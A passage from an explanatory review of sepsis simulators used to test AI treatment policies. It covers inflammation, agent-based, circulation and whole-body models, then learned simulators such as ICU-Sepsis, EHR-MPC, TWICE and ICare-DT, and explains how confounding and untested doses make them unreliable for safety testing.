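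The first equation has one term for growth and two for removal. Bacteria multiply at rate *k*<sub>pg</sub> until they near a ceiling of 20 million per millilitre. Local defences, such as antibodies already in the tissue, clear small numbers of bacteria at a rate of 1.5 per hour, fast enough to stop almost any infection, but they can remove at most 300,000 per millilitre an hour. The second removal term is killing by phagocytes.

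In the second equation, resting phagocytes become active in response to *R*, a combined signal from bacteria, damaged tissue and phagocytes that are already active. A unit of bacteria adds five times as much to *R* as a unit of damage. Active phagocytes die off at 5% an hour.

The third equation makes the phagocytes harmful as well as useful. Because of the sixth power in *f*<sub>s</sub>, damage works almost like a switch. Phagocytes cause 1.5% of the maximum damage at half the threshold level and 98% at twice the threshold. Repair is slow, at 2% an hour. In the fourth equation, *C* rises when phagocytes and damage increase, and decays by 10% an hour.

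Reynolds and colleagues show three runs of these equations, all starting with no active phagocytes, no damage and a resting level of *C*. The rates in the middle columns follow from their constants.

| Growth rate (per hour) | Starting pathogen (units) | Bacteria gained at the start (units per hour) | Bacteria removed by local defences (units per hour) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.25 | Recovery |
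| 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.26 | Lasting inflammation |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.25 | Death from infection |

In the first run the bacteria grow only slightly faster than the local defences clear them, and phagocytes make up the difference within about an hour. The bacteria disappear, then the phagocytes and the damage fade. Anti-inflammatory activity returns to normal last, so the recovering patient has weakened defences for a time.

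In the second run the phagocytes also clear the bacteria, but they take about twice as long to start reducing their numbers, and more phagocytes become active. By then the damage is large enough to sustain itself. With no bacteria left, the equations have another resting point at about 17 units of damage, where damaged tissue keeps the phagocytes active and the phagocytes keep damaging the tissue. Reynolds and colleagues call this aseptic death. Antibiotics would not help this virtual patient, because the bacteria are already gone.

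In the third run, bacteria multiply faster than phagocytes can accumulate. The damage also raises *C*, the brake, which makes this worse by weakening the phagocytes. All four quantities settle at high levels, which the paper calls septic death.

The bacterial growth rate determines which endings are possible. Below 0.51 per hour, the model cannot end in death from infection. Above 1.5, it cannot end in recovery, because even a very small number of bacteria can outgrow the local defences. Between these values, all three endings are possible, and the starting state determines which one occurs.

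The model can also test a treatment if it acts on inflammation. Reynolds and colleagues simulated an infection for ten hours, abruptly changed *C* to imitate a drug, and then continued the simulation. Without the drug, *C* was 0.303 and the virtual patient would have recovered. Raising *C* to 0.32 helped slightly, but raising it above 0.35 led to death from infection, and cutting it to 0.2 or less led to aseptic death. The same drug could therefore help or kill depending on a fairly small difference in dose. In other runs, the right dose also changed with the timing and with the growth rate of the bacteria. This fits the history of steroids in sepsis, where high doses made survival worse.

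The agreement is only about the direction of the effect. The paper marks 13 of the 21 constants as estimated, and the modellers chose them partly so that the smaller parts of the model would have the endings that doctors expect. The finished model's three endings are therefore weak evidence that it is right. No one can measure "damage" in a patient and compare it with 17 units, either. The paper describes the model as a significant oversimplification. The model is good for explaining why an immune drug might fail, but it is a poor basis for choosing a dose.

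These equations contain no randomness, so the same starting values and constants always give the same ending. Differences between virtual patients therefore have to come from their constants. In *Outcome Prediction in Mathematical Models of Immune Response to Infection*, Mai, Wang and colleagues (2015) took one starting state that always ended in death from infection and varied the constants randomly by about 10%. Of 20 virtual patients, four recovered, six died of infection and ten died of lasting inflammation.

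### Inflammation as single cells

An agent-based model simulates each cell as an "agent" that follows a few local rules, so the total number of neutrophils results from what the individual cells do, not from an equation for the total. Gary An, a surgeon, built the best-known model of this kind for sepsis from published findings about how cells behave. Researchers have since trained treatment policies in it.

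*Examining the controllability of sepsis using genetic algorithms* (Cockrell and An, 2018) describes the simulator as a flat grid of endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, with its edges joined so that nothing can fall off. Macrophages, neutrophils and several types of T cell move over the grid. Each endothelial cell responds to the signals around it by releasing its own, which spread to neighbouring squares and break down over time. An immune cell with no signal to follow walks at random. The user sets five numbers: the size of the injury, how invasive and how toxic the bacteria are, how contaminated the surroundings are, and how resilient the patient is. The virtual patient dies when damage exceeds 80%, a threshold meant to represent the limit of what organ-support machines can keep alive. A hundred steps represent 12 hours, or about seven minutes each.

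Two virtual patients with the same five numbers can have different outcomes because of chance. Early on, a neutrophil may wander to the edge of the wound, release signals and draw others after it, or it may wander the opposite way and give the bacteria a few more hours. Chance also affects which type of T cell a precursor becomes, and the program shuffles the order in which cells act at every step. Small differences early in the illness can then grow.

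Cockrell and An ran one set of five numbers 100 times, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes the sequence of chance events), and 82% of the runs ended in death. They then simulated one of these virtual patients with a fixed seed until 12 hours after the injury. From that point they simulated 100 different futures, and 68% ended in death. At 12 hours this patient was still in what the paper calls the stochastic zone, where chance influences the outcome more than the patient's present state does. Outside this zone the outcome is settled, and treatment that starts then is too late to change it.

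Some of the apparent chance comes from information the observer lacks. Cockrell and An describe the patient's state by the total amount of each signal, as a blood test would, which leaves out where on the grid the signal is. Two simulated patients with the same totals may differ in ways that determine their outcomes, just as two real patients with identical blood results can have quite different infections.

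A simulated trial therefore needs many runs of every virtual patient under every policy. With 100 runs, an estimated death rate of 82% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is larger than the benefit most treatments could plausibly provide. Equation models, by contrast, need only one run per patient.

This model can represent treatments only as changes to the signals. The user can multiply or divide the production of a chosen signal for a chosen period. The model has no heart or blood pressure, and its grid has no fixed size. Cockrell and An describe the grid as the end of one arterial branch, while *Preparing for the next pandemic* (2022) describes the grid of the same model as all the capillaries in the body. Because the rules work equally well under either description, it is hard to say what a simulated two-litre infusion would mean. A hybrid model that Pigozzo,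 Macedo and colleagues (2012) summarise in *Computational Modeling of Microabscess Formation* adds some of the missing physiology. It uses agents for the infected area and equations for the production and release of neutrophils, which creates a realistic delay before new neutrophils reach the blood. It still lacks the kind of circulation needed to simulate a vasopressor policy.

Cockrell and An argue that anyone who cannot reliably control their simplified model could not control the human immune system either. If that is right, a policy that fails in the simulator can be ruled out for patients too, although success there would not guarantee success in patients. The argument assumes that leaving parts of the body's response out of a model makes its virtual patients easier to treat, but it can do the opposite. When Reynolds and colleagues set the anti-inflammatory response to zero in their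 model, virtual patients died from smaller infections than before. Any simulator that omits one of the body's safeguards may have virtual patients who are more fragile than real ones, so a failure also needs checking before anyone rejects the policy.

### The circulation

Mean arterial pressure depends on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist the flow:

$$\mathrm{MAP}=\frac{CO\times SVR}{80}+CVP$$

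*CO* is cardiac output, the litres of blood the heart pumps each minute. *SVR* is systemic vascular resistance, the resistance of all the body's vessels outside the lungs. *CVP* is central venous pressure, which is added because the difference between arterial and venous pressure drives blood flow. Both pressures are in mmHg.

The 80 converts between units of resistance. Dividing a pressure in mmHg by a flow in litres a minute gives a resistance in Wood units. OpenAnesthesia's *Calculation of Pulmonary and Systemic Vascular Resistance* explains that one Wood unit equals 80 of the older units (dyn·s/cm⁵) that hospitals usually use for the body's vessels. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Hemodynamic Parameters* (2020), a reference table for staff, gives normal values of 4 to 8 L/min for cardiac output and 800 to 1,200 for resistance in the older units. A healthy person with an output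 of 5, a resistance of 1,200 and a CVP of 5 therefore has a MAP of 80.

Doctors calculate resistance from the other three numbers with this same formula, so it is true of every patient by definition and can't be used to predict the effect of a treatment. A simulator also has to model how output, resistance and venous pressure each respond to a dose. The invented patient below has septic shock, and the target is 65.

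| Treatment and response | CO (L/min) | SVR | CVP (mmHg) | MAP (mmHg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 500 | 5 | 55 |
| Vasopressor; output unchanged | 8.0 | 600 | 5 | 65 |
| Vasopressor; output falls by a tenth | 7.2 | 600 | 5 | 59 |
| Fluid; the heart pumps more | 9.3 | 500 | 7 | 65 |
| Fluid; the heart does not respond | 8.0 | 500 | 7 | 57 |

The same vasopressor dose reaches the target or misses it depending on whether the heart can keep pumping against the higher resistance. The case in the last row is common in practice, so a simulator in which fluid always works would make a generous fluid policy look much better than it is.

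Compartment models calculate these responses by dividing the circulation into a few containers, such as the heart, the arteries and the veins, with blood flowing between them. The simplest version treats the arteries as one elastic container:

$$E\,\frac{dP}{dt}=Q-\frac{P-CVP}{R}$$

Here *P* is the pressure in the arteries, *Q* the flow from the heart, *R* the resistance of the vessels and *E* their elasticity, the extra blood they hold for each extra mmHg. If more blood flows in than out, the pressure rises. When the two flows are equal, the left side is zero and *P* = *QR* + *CVP*, which is the MAP formula without the unit conversion. Unlike that formula, the equation also gives the pressure at every moment as it moves to a new level after a change in resistance. The German physiologist Otto Frank introduced this kind of model, known as a windkessel, to describe the pumping of the heart.

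A model needs a separate container for the veins because they hold most of the blood and their pressure determines how well the heart fills. It also needs one for the surrounding tissue, because fluid leaks out of the blood. Suppose the veins hold 100 mL more for each extra mmHg of pressure. If 200 mL of a litre of salt solution stays in the blood and all of it collects in the veins, the pressure there rises by 2 mmHg. In a model with no tissue for the other 800 mL to leak into, it would rise by 10 mmHg. The leak is larger in sepsis and changes over the course of the illness.

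Reflexes help keep blood pressure stable. Sensors in the large arteries detect a fall, and within seconds the nervous system speeds up the heart and narrows the vessels. A model represents this as a feedback rule that adjusts heart rate and resistance according to the gap between the actual pressure and a set point. The simulation can mislead if the rule is too strong, because the virtual patient then compensates for the policy's mistakes, or if the rule is missing, because every dosing error then has its full effect. Sedatives and sepsis both weaken the reflexes, so a rule fitted to healthy adults is likely to be too strong.

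Vasopressors need a model of their own, usually in two steps. The first calculates the concentration of the drug in the blood from the infusion rate and the speed at which the body removes it. If half of the drug disappears every two minutes, the concentration gets 97% of the way to its new level within ten minutes of a change in dose. The second step turns the concentration *c* into an effect on resistance, usually with a curve that levels off:

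$$\text{effect}=E_{max}\,\frac{c^{\,n}}{c_{50}^{\,n}+c^{\,n}}$$

*E*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible effect, *c*<sub>50</sub> is the concentration that gives half of it, and *n* sets the steepness of the curve. In an invented patient for whom *n* is 1, an infusion of 0.2 micrograms per kg per minute gives half the maximum effect. Doubling the dose to 0.4 gives 67% of the maximum, and doubling it again gives 80%. If the patient's vessels respond poorly, as they often do in septic shock, and it takes 0.4 to reach half the maximum, the 0.2 dose gives 33% instead of 50%. If the simulator uses the first curve and the patient has the second, the policy will pass its test but underdose the patient by a wide margin.

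With these parts, a circulation model takes in fluid and vasopressor doses minute by minute and returns pressure, heart rate and output. It can show the effect of a sudden dose change, which no inflammation model can do. In the model's plain form, however, the patient's illness changes only when the user changes it, so a virtual patient who spends three days at 65 mmHg looks the same whether the policy is harmful or good.

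### Whole-body engines

The American company Applied Research Associates developed BioGears, an open-source program for medical training and research. Pulse, an engine from the software company Kitware, grew out of the same code. Both engines connect models of many organs, so a dose of fluid affects the heart, kidneys and lungs together.

McDaniel and colleagues describe BioGears as an electrical circuit, with pressure as voltage and blood flow as current. Each organ has a small windkessel, mostly with two resistances and one elastic element. The heart pumps because its elasticity changes during each beat. The program also models pressure reflexes, gas exchange in the lungs, urine production, and drug concentrations and effects. All values are averages over an organ, so the program cannot show poor flow in one part of the gut while the rest is well supplied, a pattern common in sepsis. The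 developers accepted this limit so that the simulation could run faster than real time.

To simulate sepsis, McDaniel and colleagues added the mouse-based inflammation equations of Chow and others. Those equations begin with an injection of endotoxin, which does not multiply, so the team used a second published model to simulate the infection, in which bacteria grow in tissue and leak into the blood. The barrier between the two has to open to let neutrophils in, which also lets more bacteria out. The team then removed the inflammation model's terms for blood pressure, because BioGears already calculates pressure from the circuit, and retuned about a dozen constants so that the combined model gave a suitable response.

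Unlike the earlier models, BioGears with sepsis has an infection that gets worse and a circulation that responds to fluids and drugs. It is also the hardest of them to check. One part comes from a model of lung infection with a particular bacterium, which the team generalised to any bacterium in any tissue. Another part comes from mice, and the circulation comes from human physiology. Each part may be reasonable alone, but a vasopressor policy depends on how they are connected, such as how much and how fast a given level of inflammation widens the vessels. The paper presents the model as a tool for research and for teaching staff. In a later training use, *Physiology-driven reversible dynamic synthetic tissue model for responsive moulage* (2026) uses it to drive an artificial wound for students to treat, and notes that other bacteria would need new constants and perhaps new interactions.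 Training needs a patient who gets worse in a believable way, but a safety test is a different context of use, in which the blood pressure must be right to within a few mmHg.

*Mathematical modeling of septic shock based on clinical data* (Yamanaka, Uchida and colleagues, 2019) also models blood pressure and the immune response together, but uses data from patients instead of mice. Nallajennugari and colleagues describe a digital twin (a simulator matched to an individual patient) that Lal and others built for the first 24 hours of sepsis. It simulates organ systems that affect each other, from the heart to the kidneys, and includes the treatments that doctors give step by step.

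Digital twins have succeeded in heart medicine, for example in locating the tissue to destroy in a heart with a dangerous rhythm. *Digital Twins and Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mechanical Circulatory Support Decisions* (2026) warns against expecting the same in patients whose circulation is failing. In the successful cases, the anatomy stays the same for months, the treatment is a single well-defined act, and a detailed scan is available to fit the model. Patients with failing circulation change hour by hour, and staff adjust their treatment continuously. The article cites a recent review that found digital twins in adult critical care were still mostly in development and feasibility studies.

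### Matching the simulator to the treatment

| | Inflammation equations (Clermont, Reynolds) | Simulated cells (An) | Circulation models | Whole-body engine with sepsis (BioGears) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time scale | Hours to days | Seven-minute steps, over days or weeks | Seconds to hours | Seconds to days |
| Treatments represented | Drugs that act on immune signals | Raising or lowering immune signals | Fluids and vasopressors | Fluids, vasopressors and other drugs |
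| Chance | None | Built in | Usually none | Usually none |
| Data needed | Levels of signals and cells over time, so far mostly from mice | Laboratory findings on cell behaviour, and the general course of sepsis | Pressure, output, blood volume and responses to doses | Data for both parts and for the links between them |
| Known omissions | Heart, vessels, blood volume | The same, and any real physical size | Infection, recovery and death | Uneven flow within organs; differences between bacteria |

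The classic sepsis models in the first two columns were built to study immune drugs, which sepsis researchers were trying to develop at the time. But most AI policies for sepsis, including the AI Clinician, choose doses of fluid and vasopressor. Buyers and reviewers may miss this mismatch when a simulator has "sepsis" in its name. They can check for it quickly by asking the developer to double the norepinephrine dose and show which equation changes.

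The three written limits for a vasopressor policy do not all need the same simulator. For dose jumps, a circulation model with a good drug-response curve may be enough, because the danger comes within minutes. Time below 65 mmHg over a day also depends on how the illness develops, so the team needs either a model that includes the infection or a set of scripted declines in which vascular resistance falls by a fixed amount each hour. The scripts are crude, but a reviewer can read them and the team can make them as severe as it likes. Testing the limit on total fluid requires a model with leaking vessels and working kidneys, because otherwise the virtual patients will keep the fluid they receive and need less of it than real patients do.

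Survival is the hardest output to get from any of these models. Patients can die in the inflammation models, but fluids and vasopressors have no effect on whether they do. Circulation models respond to both treatments but do not simulate death. A simulator that combines the two has to assume how much an hour at a blood pressure of 55 mmHg adds to a patient's risk of dying, and there is no agreed physiological value for this. Some teams fit the simulator to hospital records instead, because these include many patients who spent such an hour and whose outcome is known.

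## Choosing a simulator learned from patient records

Modellers fit a learned simulator to records of thousands of hospital stays, so they don't have to write equations for the heart or the immune system. Its weakness is that its rules all depend on which treatments doctors chose to give, and to whom.

### Small benchmark simulators

Many AI papers on sepsis test their algorithms on one of two small simulators, both free to download and quick to run. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) is the source of the older one. Its rules are written by hand, so it is not really a learned simulator, but it clearly shows how a learned one can go wrong.

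The simulator's patients have four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), each with a few levels such as low, normal and high. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more. At every step the policy turns antibiotics, a vasopressor and a ventilator on or off, so there are eight possible actions. Each treatment raises or lowers certain vital signs with fixed probabilities. A patient dies when three or more vital signs are abnormal, and goes home when all four are normal and all treatments have stopped. The simulator has 1,440 states, one for each combination of vital signs, running treatments and diabetes status.

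These rules are far too crude for a safety test. Under them, a patient whose only problem is dangerously low blood pressure cannot die. The vasopressor has no dose and fluids are not included, so the example limits on dose jumps and total fluid cannot be checked. Neither can the limit on time below 65 mmHg.

The simulator is useful because researchers know exactly how it works. They can generate records from it, apply a method to the records alone, and then use the simulator to check whether the method was right. Oberst and Sontag did this with 1,000 simulated patients, treated by a policy that was nearly perfect because it had access to every variable. They then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records, built a table of transition probabilities from what was left, and derived a new policy from the table. Off-policy evaluation and a simulation using the learned table both rated the new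 policy above the old one, but it did much worse than the old one in the original simulator.

The new policy stopped treatment in patients whose glucose was dangerously low. In the records, patients with three normal vital signs usually went home once treatment stopped. Because the simulator's table had no column for glucose, it gave patients with normal vital signs and low glucose the same high probability of going home.

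Oberst and Sontag also suggest a way to find such errors when no true simulator exists. The learned model replays each recorded patient under the new policy while keeping that patient's luck the same, and doctors read the charts of those who died in reality but survive in the replay. This experiment also had such patients, 10% of the total. The replay depends on an assumption that no data can test, because two mechanisms can produce identical transition probabilities and still imply different outcomes for a particular patient. It is therefore more useful for choosing which charts to read than for estimating how many patients would die.

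In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tang and Wiens (2021) used the same simulator to compare ways of choosing between policies. They trained 96 policies on simulated records, ranked them with several evaluation methods, and compared each ranking with the true one. Fitted Q-evaluation came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect order). A learned simulator, made of neural networks trained to predict the next state and reward, reached 0.66 and gave almost every policy a score near zero. Hospital records are a much harder case, because the simulated doctors chose treatments at random and the data covered 10,000 patients with only a few simple variables.

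For the second benchmark, *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) rebuilt the AI Clinician's transition table from the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. The table has 716 states, the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, and four-hour steps. They published it so that other researchers would not have to apply for the patient data or repeat the long job of cleaning it. Small differences in cleaning had led to slightly different simulators, and a standard version lets researchers compare algorithms fairly. Five common RL algorithms needed between about 105,000 and 387,000 simulated patients to settle on a policy, and their survival rates ranged from 79% to 86%, so the task is hard enough to show differences between them. Because the table is finite, it also suits formal verification, in which software checks a policy by mathematical proof.

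| Policy in ICU-Sepsis | Simulated survival |
|---|---|
| Random doses | 78% |
| The doctors' doses, estimated from the records | 78% |
| The best possible policy in the table | 88% |

Random doses of fluid and vasopressor appear as good as a doctor's in this simulator because of how its table handles rare doses. If doctors gave a dose fewer than about 20 times in a given state, Choudhary and colleagues replaced its effect with the average effect of the doses that doctors gave more often in that state. An algorithm can therefore choose any dose without crashing the program, and the table doesn't rely on effects estimated from very little data.

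This is a serious defect in a safety test. Suppose a policy orders the maximum vasopressor dose for patients who already have high blood pressure, which doctors almost never did for such patients. The simulator substitutes one of the doctors' usual doses without reporting the change, and the simulated patients do about as well as everyone else. The most reckless doses are the most likely to be replaced, so they look no worse than average care.

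The 88% may also be too high, because some entries in the table look favourable by luck and the best policy selects them, as the AI Clinician may have done. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using the simulator to guide medical practice, and note that it leaves out sudden dose changes, among other things. Readers can easily miss that warning when a later paper reports that its algorithm "improves survival" on ICU-Sepsis.

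### Turning a record into a simulator

Larger learned simulators are based on the idea of a world model. The review *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model by the probability of the next state given the current state and the action. The AI Clinician's transition table and ICU-Sepsis both fit this definition. A neural network can represent the state in more detail, as dozens of measurements or a compressed summary of a patient's whole history. The review distinguishes world models from generative models, which produce realistic samples. A model that generates convincing patient records may still get the effect of a treatment wrong.

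*Sepsis World Model* (Kiani, Wang and Xu, 2019) was an early attempt to learn a simulator from MIMIC data. One network compressed 46 measurements into 30 numbers, and another predicted the next set of numbers from the patient's history and the dose. Further networks predicted whether the stay would end and whether the patient would survive. The end-of-stay network was right 97% of the time, but always answering "the stay continues" would be right about 92% of the time, because sepsis stays in MIMIC-III last about 13 four-hour blocks on average. When Kiani and colleagues trained policies in the simulator, the simulated stays were unrealistically short and the policies tended to repeat one action. Rewarding improvements in organ function at each step made the doses more realistic, but the stays remained too short. The researchers suspected that the simulator had overfitted to a few treatments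 that happened to precede good outcomes.

Newer systems, called generative record models, learn to predict the next entry in a patient's record, much as a language model learns to predict the next word of a text. Each entry consists of one or more tokens, the items in the model's vocabulary, such as a lactate result in a certain range, an order for an antibiotic, or the passing of four hours. Given a record up to this morning, the model generates a possible record of the afternoon, one token at a time. If it does this 50 times and the patient needs a ventilator in ten of those records, the forecast risk is 20%.

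A model trained to continue patient records becomes a simulator when a researcher adds a treatment to a record. For example, the researcher inserts an order for norepinephrine at two o'clock, lets the model continue the record, and compares the results with continuations without the order.

In *EHR-MPC*, Pickard, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a treatment planner on this principle. They trained the record model on 36,930 intensive-care patients from eight hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. At each decision, the planner draws up several possible sequences of treatment, writes each into the patient's record, simulates what follows, and scores the results, for example by predicted mortality. It recommends the first step of the best sequence and repeats the process when new measurements arrive. Because the goal is used only in the scoring, a doctor can change it without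 retraining the model, whereas an RL policy has its goal built in during training.

The planner depends entirely on how the record model responds to a drug. Pickard and colleagues tested that response by inserting the same drug token 1 to 20 times into the records of very sick patients, as if the dose had gone up, and predicting mortality.

| Drug tokens inserted | 1 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
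| Steroids | 38% | 39% | 37% | 22% | 12% |
| Vasopressors | 49% | 66% | 73% | 62% | 52% |
| Antibiotics | 44% | 48% | 41% | 47% | 50% |

The team takes the differences between drugs as a sign that the model is sensitive to treatment in a drug-specific way. The model is sensitive, but its responses don't match any known pharmacology. Predicted mortality rises by half as the vasopressor tokens increase to ten, then falls almost back to where it started. Enough steroid cuts predicted mortality by two thirds, whereas trials in sepsis suggest at most a modest benefit. When the team set the planner to minimise mortality, it recommended more steroids than the doctors had given, which the team counts as agreement with the trials. But a planner using the top row of this table would favour steroids whatever the trials had found.

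Pickard and colleagues then ran the planner's policy and a standard RL policy on simulated patients, and the planner did better. Those patients came from the same kind of record model the planner used to choose its treatments. To reduce this overlap, the team planned with an early version of the model, saved 40% of the way through training, and scored the policies with a later one, and the planner still did better. This guards against quirks of a single version, but both versions learned from the same records, so they share any error that comes from those records.

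Pickard and colleagues also treat agreement between simulation and off-policy evaluation as stronger evidence than either alone. But agreement adds little when both methods lack the same information. In Oberst and Sontag's experiment, both methods ranked the worse policy higher because both used records that lacked glucose. Pickard and colleagues acknowledge that the records are confounded and that the simulated patients may be unreliable under rarely used treatments.

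### Confounding by indication

Sicker patients receive more treatment, and in a simulator this confounding can reverse the effect of a drug.

Suppose 200 patients have the same recorded blood pressure, 60 mmHg. Half are recovering. The other half are getting worse, which a doctor can see at the bedside from their cold, mottled skin and growing confusion, but the records don't include these signs. Norepinephrine raises every patient's chance of reaching 65 mmHg within the hour by 20 percentage points.

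| Condition, visible only at the bedside | Patients | Number given norepinephrine | Chance of reaching 65 without it | Chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting worse | 100 | 80 | 20% | 40% |
| Recovering | 100 | 10 | 70% | 90% |

Of the 90 patients given norepinephrine, 41 (46%) reach the target blood pressure, compared with 67 of the 110 untreated patients (61%). A model trained on these records will predict that the drug lowers the chance of reaching the target by 15 points, when the drug actually raises that chance by 20 points. A policy tested in this simulator would do better by withholding the drug.

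More patients would not help, because even 200 million would give the same percentages, only more precisely. If a doctor has just ordered norepinephrine, 46% is the correct forecast, because the order is good evidence that the patient looked ill. But 46% is the wrong estimate of what would happen if a policy with no information about the patient's skin gave the drug to everyone at 60 mmHg. A simulated trial needs that estimate to be right, and forecasting tests do not check it.

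A model can correct for some confounding when the record contains the doctor's reasons for treatment. If nurses had charted the mottled skin, the model could compare treated and untreated patients separately among those with and without it, and recover the 20 points. But this also requires enough untreated patients among the very sick, and intensive care records often have too few.

### TWICE: testing a simulator with the wrong treatment

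Lyu, Li and colleagues looked for this error in *TWICE* (November 2026). They trained a record model of 79 million parameters on 127,332 intensive-care patients from Mass General Brigham, the health system that also supplied the data for EHR-MPC. The model forecasts very well. On 19 clinical events, such as a new need for a ventilator, it matched the best of 144 models trained specifically for those events, with an average score of 0.836 against 0.834. The score is the chance that a patient who will have the event gets a higher predicted risk than one who will not.

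To test treatments, the team picked moments after which doctors commonly act, such as a high potassium reading or low blood pressure. For each patient, they simulated 50 futures with a drug order inserted and 50 with all the tested drugs forbidden. They placed the order after the usual delay, which was 33 minutes for low blood pressure, and used the same random numbers in both sets so the futures were identical up to the order. After the order, care continued as the model predicted. The comparison therefore estimates the effect of ordering a drug now and then continuing as usual, which is not enough for a trial of a whole policy.

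The controls are the most useful part of the study. They were fixed in advance and were of three kinds. The first was side effects. Doctors do not order insulin because they want a patient's glucose to fall too far, so the link between insulin and low glucose should be fairly free of confounding. The second was an inert drug. Pantoprazole, which protects the stomach, should not change blood pressure or potassium within hours. If the model predicts that it does, the model is treating any order as a sign of illness. The third was an opposite treatment, which should make the problem worse.

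| Situation | Order written in | Predicted event | Correct direction | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High potassium | Insulin | Glucose below 70 mg/dL within 6 hours | Up | +0.031 |
| Start of ventilation | Dexmedetomidine, a sedative | Heart rate below 50 within 6 hours | Up | +0.033 |
| High potassium | Insulin, a correct treatment | Potassium below 5.5 mmol/L at the next test within 4 hours | Up | +0.018 |
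| High potassium | Potassium chloride, the opposite treatment | The same | Down | +0.013 |
| Low blood pressure | Norepinephrine, the correct treatment | MAP of at least 65 at the next reading within an hour | Up | −0.014 |

The model predicted the side effects correctly, and pantoprazole barely changed its forecasts. Wherever the drug's effect was distinguishable from zero, it was 0.006 or less. The model had therefore learned something real about drugs, and a team that checked only these two controls would have been encouraged.

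In the simulator, potassium chloride helped correct high potassium almost as much as insulin did. In reality, it adds potassium, which can stop the heart of a patient who already has too much. Lyu and colleagues think the simulator got this wrong because doctors sometimes judge a high reading to be false, because blood cells burst in the sample tube, and give potassium anyway. The next test is then normal, so the model learned that normal results follow potassium orders. A policy that gave potassium to patients who really had too much would therefore pass a safety test in this simulator.

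Norepinephrine moved the forecast in the wrong direction, as in the invented example, but by much less. Nicardipine, which widens blood vessels and should lower blood pressure further, did not make the forecast worse. In all four situations with an opposite treatment, the forecast did not show the harm that treatment should have caused.

The potassium figures come from only 221 patients. On the outcome the team had named as primary, a reading below 6.0 within two hours, the effects were smaller (+0.011 for insulin and +0.007 for potassium chloride, the latter not clearly different from zero). The model records potassium in ten broad ranges, so it is better at showing the direction of a change than its size. Even when the direction is right, the effect is very small. Insulin is a standard emergency treatment for high potassium, but the simulated increase was under two percentage points, which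 is hardly a treatment effect.

Lyu and colleagues also fitted a standard statistical model of treatment effects to the same kind of records, and it did worse. It estimated the effect of norepinephrine on reaching 65 mmHg at −0.147, which has the wrong sign, and it also got the sign of insulin's effect wrong. This suggests that the errors come from the records and that a better network would not remove them.

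The team then imitated two real trials. ROSE had found that a muscle-paralysing drug made no difference to deaths in severe lung injury, and the simulation matched this, with a change in the risk of death of +0.013. RECOVERY had found that the steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among ventilated COVID-19 patients, with a rate ratio of 0.64, or about a third fewer deaths. The simulation gave a risk ratio of 0.95. Both results have the same explanation, which is that the simulator hardly responds to any drug. No single order in either simulation, pantoprazole included, moved the predicted risk of death by more than 0.025, and a simulator like this will match every trial that finds no effect. The comparisons were also rough, with 36 and 32 simulated patients, different endpoints and, for RECOVERY, a COVID-19 diagnosis taken from the discharge code.

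Other learned simulators have mostly been tested less strictly. Chang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Organ-Agents*, built a simulator of sepsis patients in which a separate language model represents each of nine body systems. They measured its forecasting error and asked 15 intensive-care doctors to rate the realism of the simulated patients, which scored 3.9 out of 5. They also simulated different fluid strategies and compared the results with those of similar real patients who had received the same strategies. In the invented example above, a simulator with the wrong sign for norepinephrine's effect would pass this last check, because it would reproduce the 46% rate at which treated patients reached the target. Lyu and colleagues mention another model, FlatASCEND, that correctly predicted the direction of 6 of 10 drug effects but failed on a drug that should have had no effect.

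### ICare-DT: doses that no patient has received

Confounding is one obstacle. Another is that a new policy may treat patients in a way that appears nowhere in the records. The simulator will still predict an outcome, and nothing in its output distinguishes that prediction from one based on thousands of patients.

*ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026), also from November, tested for this problem directly. The team's own model, trained on 140,473 intensive-care stays across the United States, forecasts vital signs from an hourly record. In all 12 settings tested, its forecasts improved as it read more of a patient's record. The improvement vanished when the team replaced the new hours with hours from a similar patient, so it came from the patient's own data.

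Nobody knows a drug's true effect on an individual in a real record, so the team made records with known effects. They took real stays, replaced the treatments with simulated doses, and added responses of a chosen size to the measurements, but only at hours when staff had taken a measurement. A classifier trained to tell the altered records from real ones did only slightly better than chance (0.572 against 0.5). After a period of dosing and a drug-free interval, each patient received either no treatment or continuous treatment, which no patient in the training data had received.

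The team tested 16 standard methods for learning treatment effects on this task, including the Causal Transformer and G-Net, which are designed for sequences of treatment. None did better than predicting that the drug had no effect on anyone. The team's own method for the task, ICare-RH, failed its placebo checks on real records, so they did not score it there.

Part of the difficulty is that hospitals take some measurements infrequently. In a sample of 400 stays, the recorded heart rate changed in 57% of hours, but creatinine, a marker of kidney function, changed in only 4%. Even models given the true effects during training could recover the effect on heart rate but not on creatinine. A simulator learned from such records may therefore have almost no data from which to learn that a policy slowly harms the kidneys.

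This test was deliberately hard, and a policy that stays close to doctors' usual doses would face an easier one. But researchers most want a simulator for doses that doctors have not tried. They need one less for a policy close to usual practice, because more patients in the records were treated as it recommends.

### Repairing the response to treatment

Researchers who build these models mostly accept the results and argue that the response to treatment can come from somewhere other than the records.

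When Li and colleagues gave a learner the general form of the response, the way patients varied and the way hospitals recorded the measurements, it recovered the effects from the same records without access to the true values. It explained 30 to 40% of the differences between patients at one effect size. That is a gain over zero, but the team had written the response themselves and so could describe it exactly. For a real drug, the form has to come from pharmacology, such as the dose curve that levels off in circulation models, and it may be wrong.

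A hybrid simulator supplies some of that structure. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021) places a simple windkessel model of the circulation inside a neural network trained on MIMIC-III. The network uses a patient's history to estimate the resistance and elasticity of the vessels and the blood pumped per beat, and fixed equations turn these into blood pressure. An RL algorithm uses the estimates to choose among nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor every hour.

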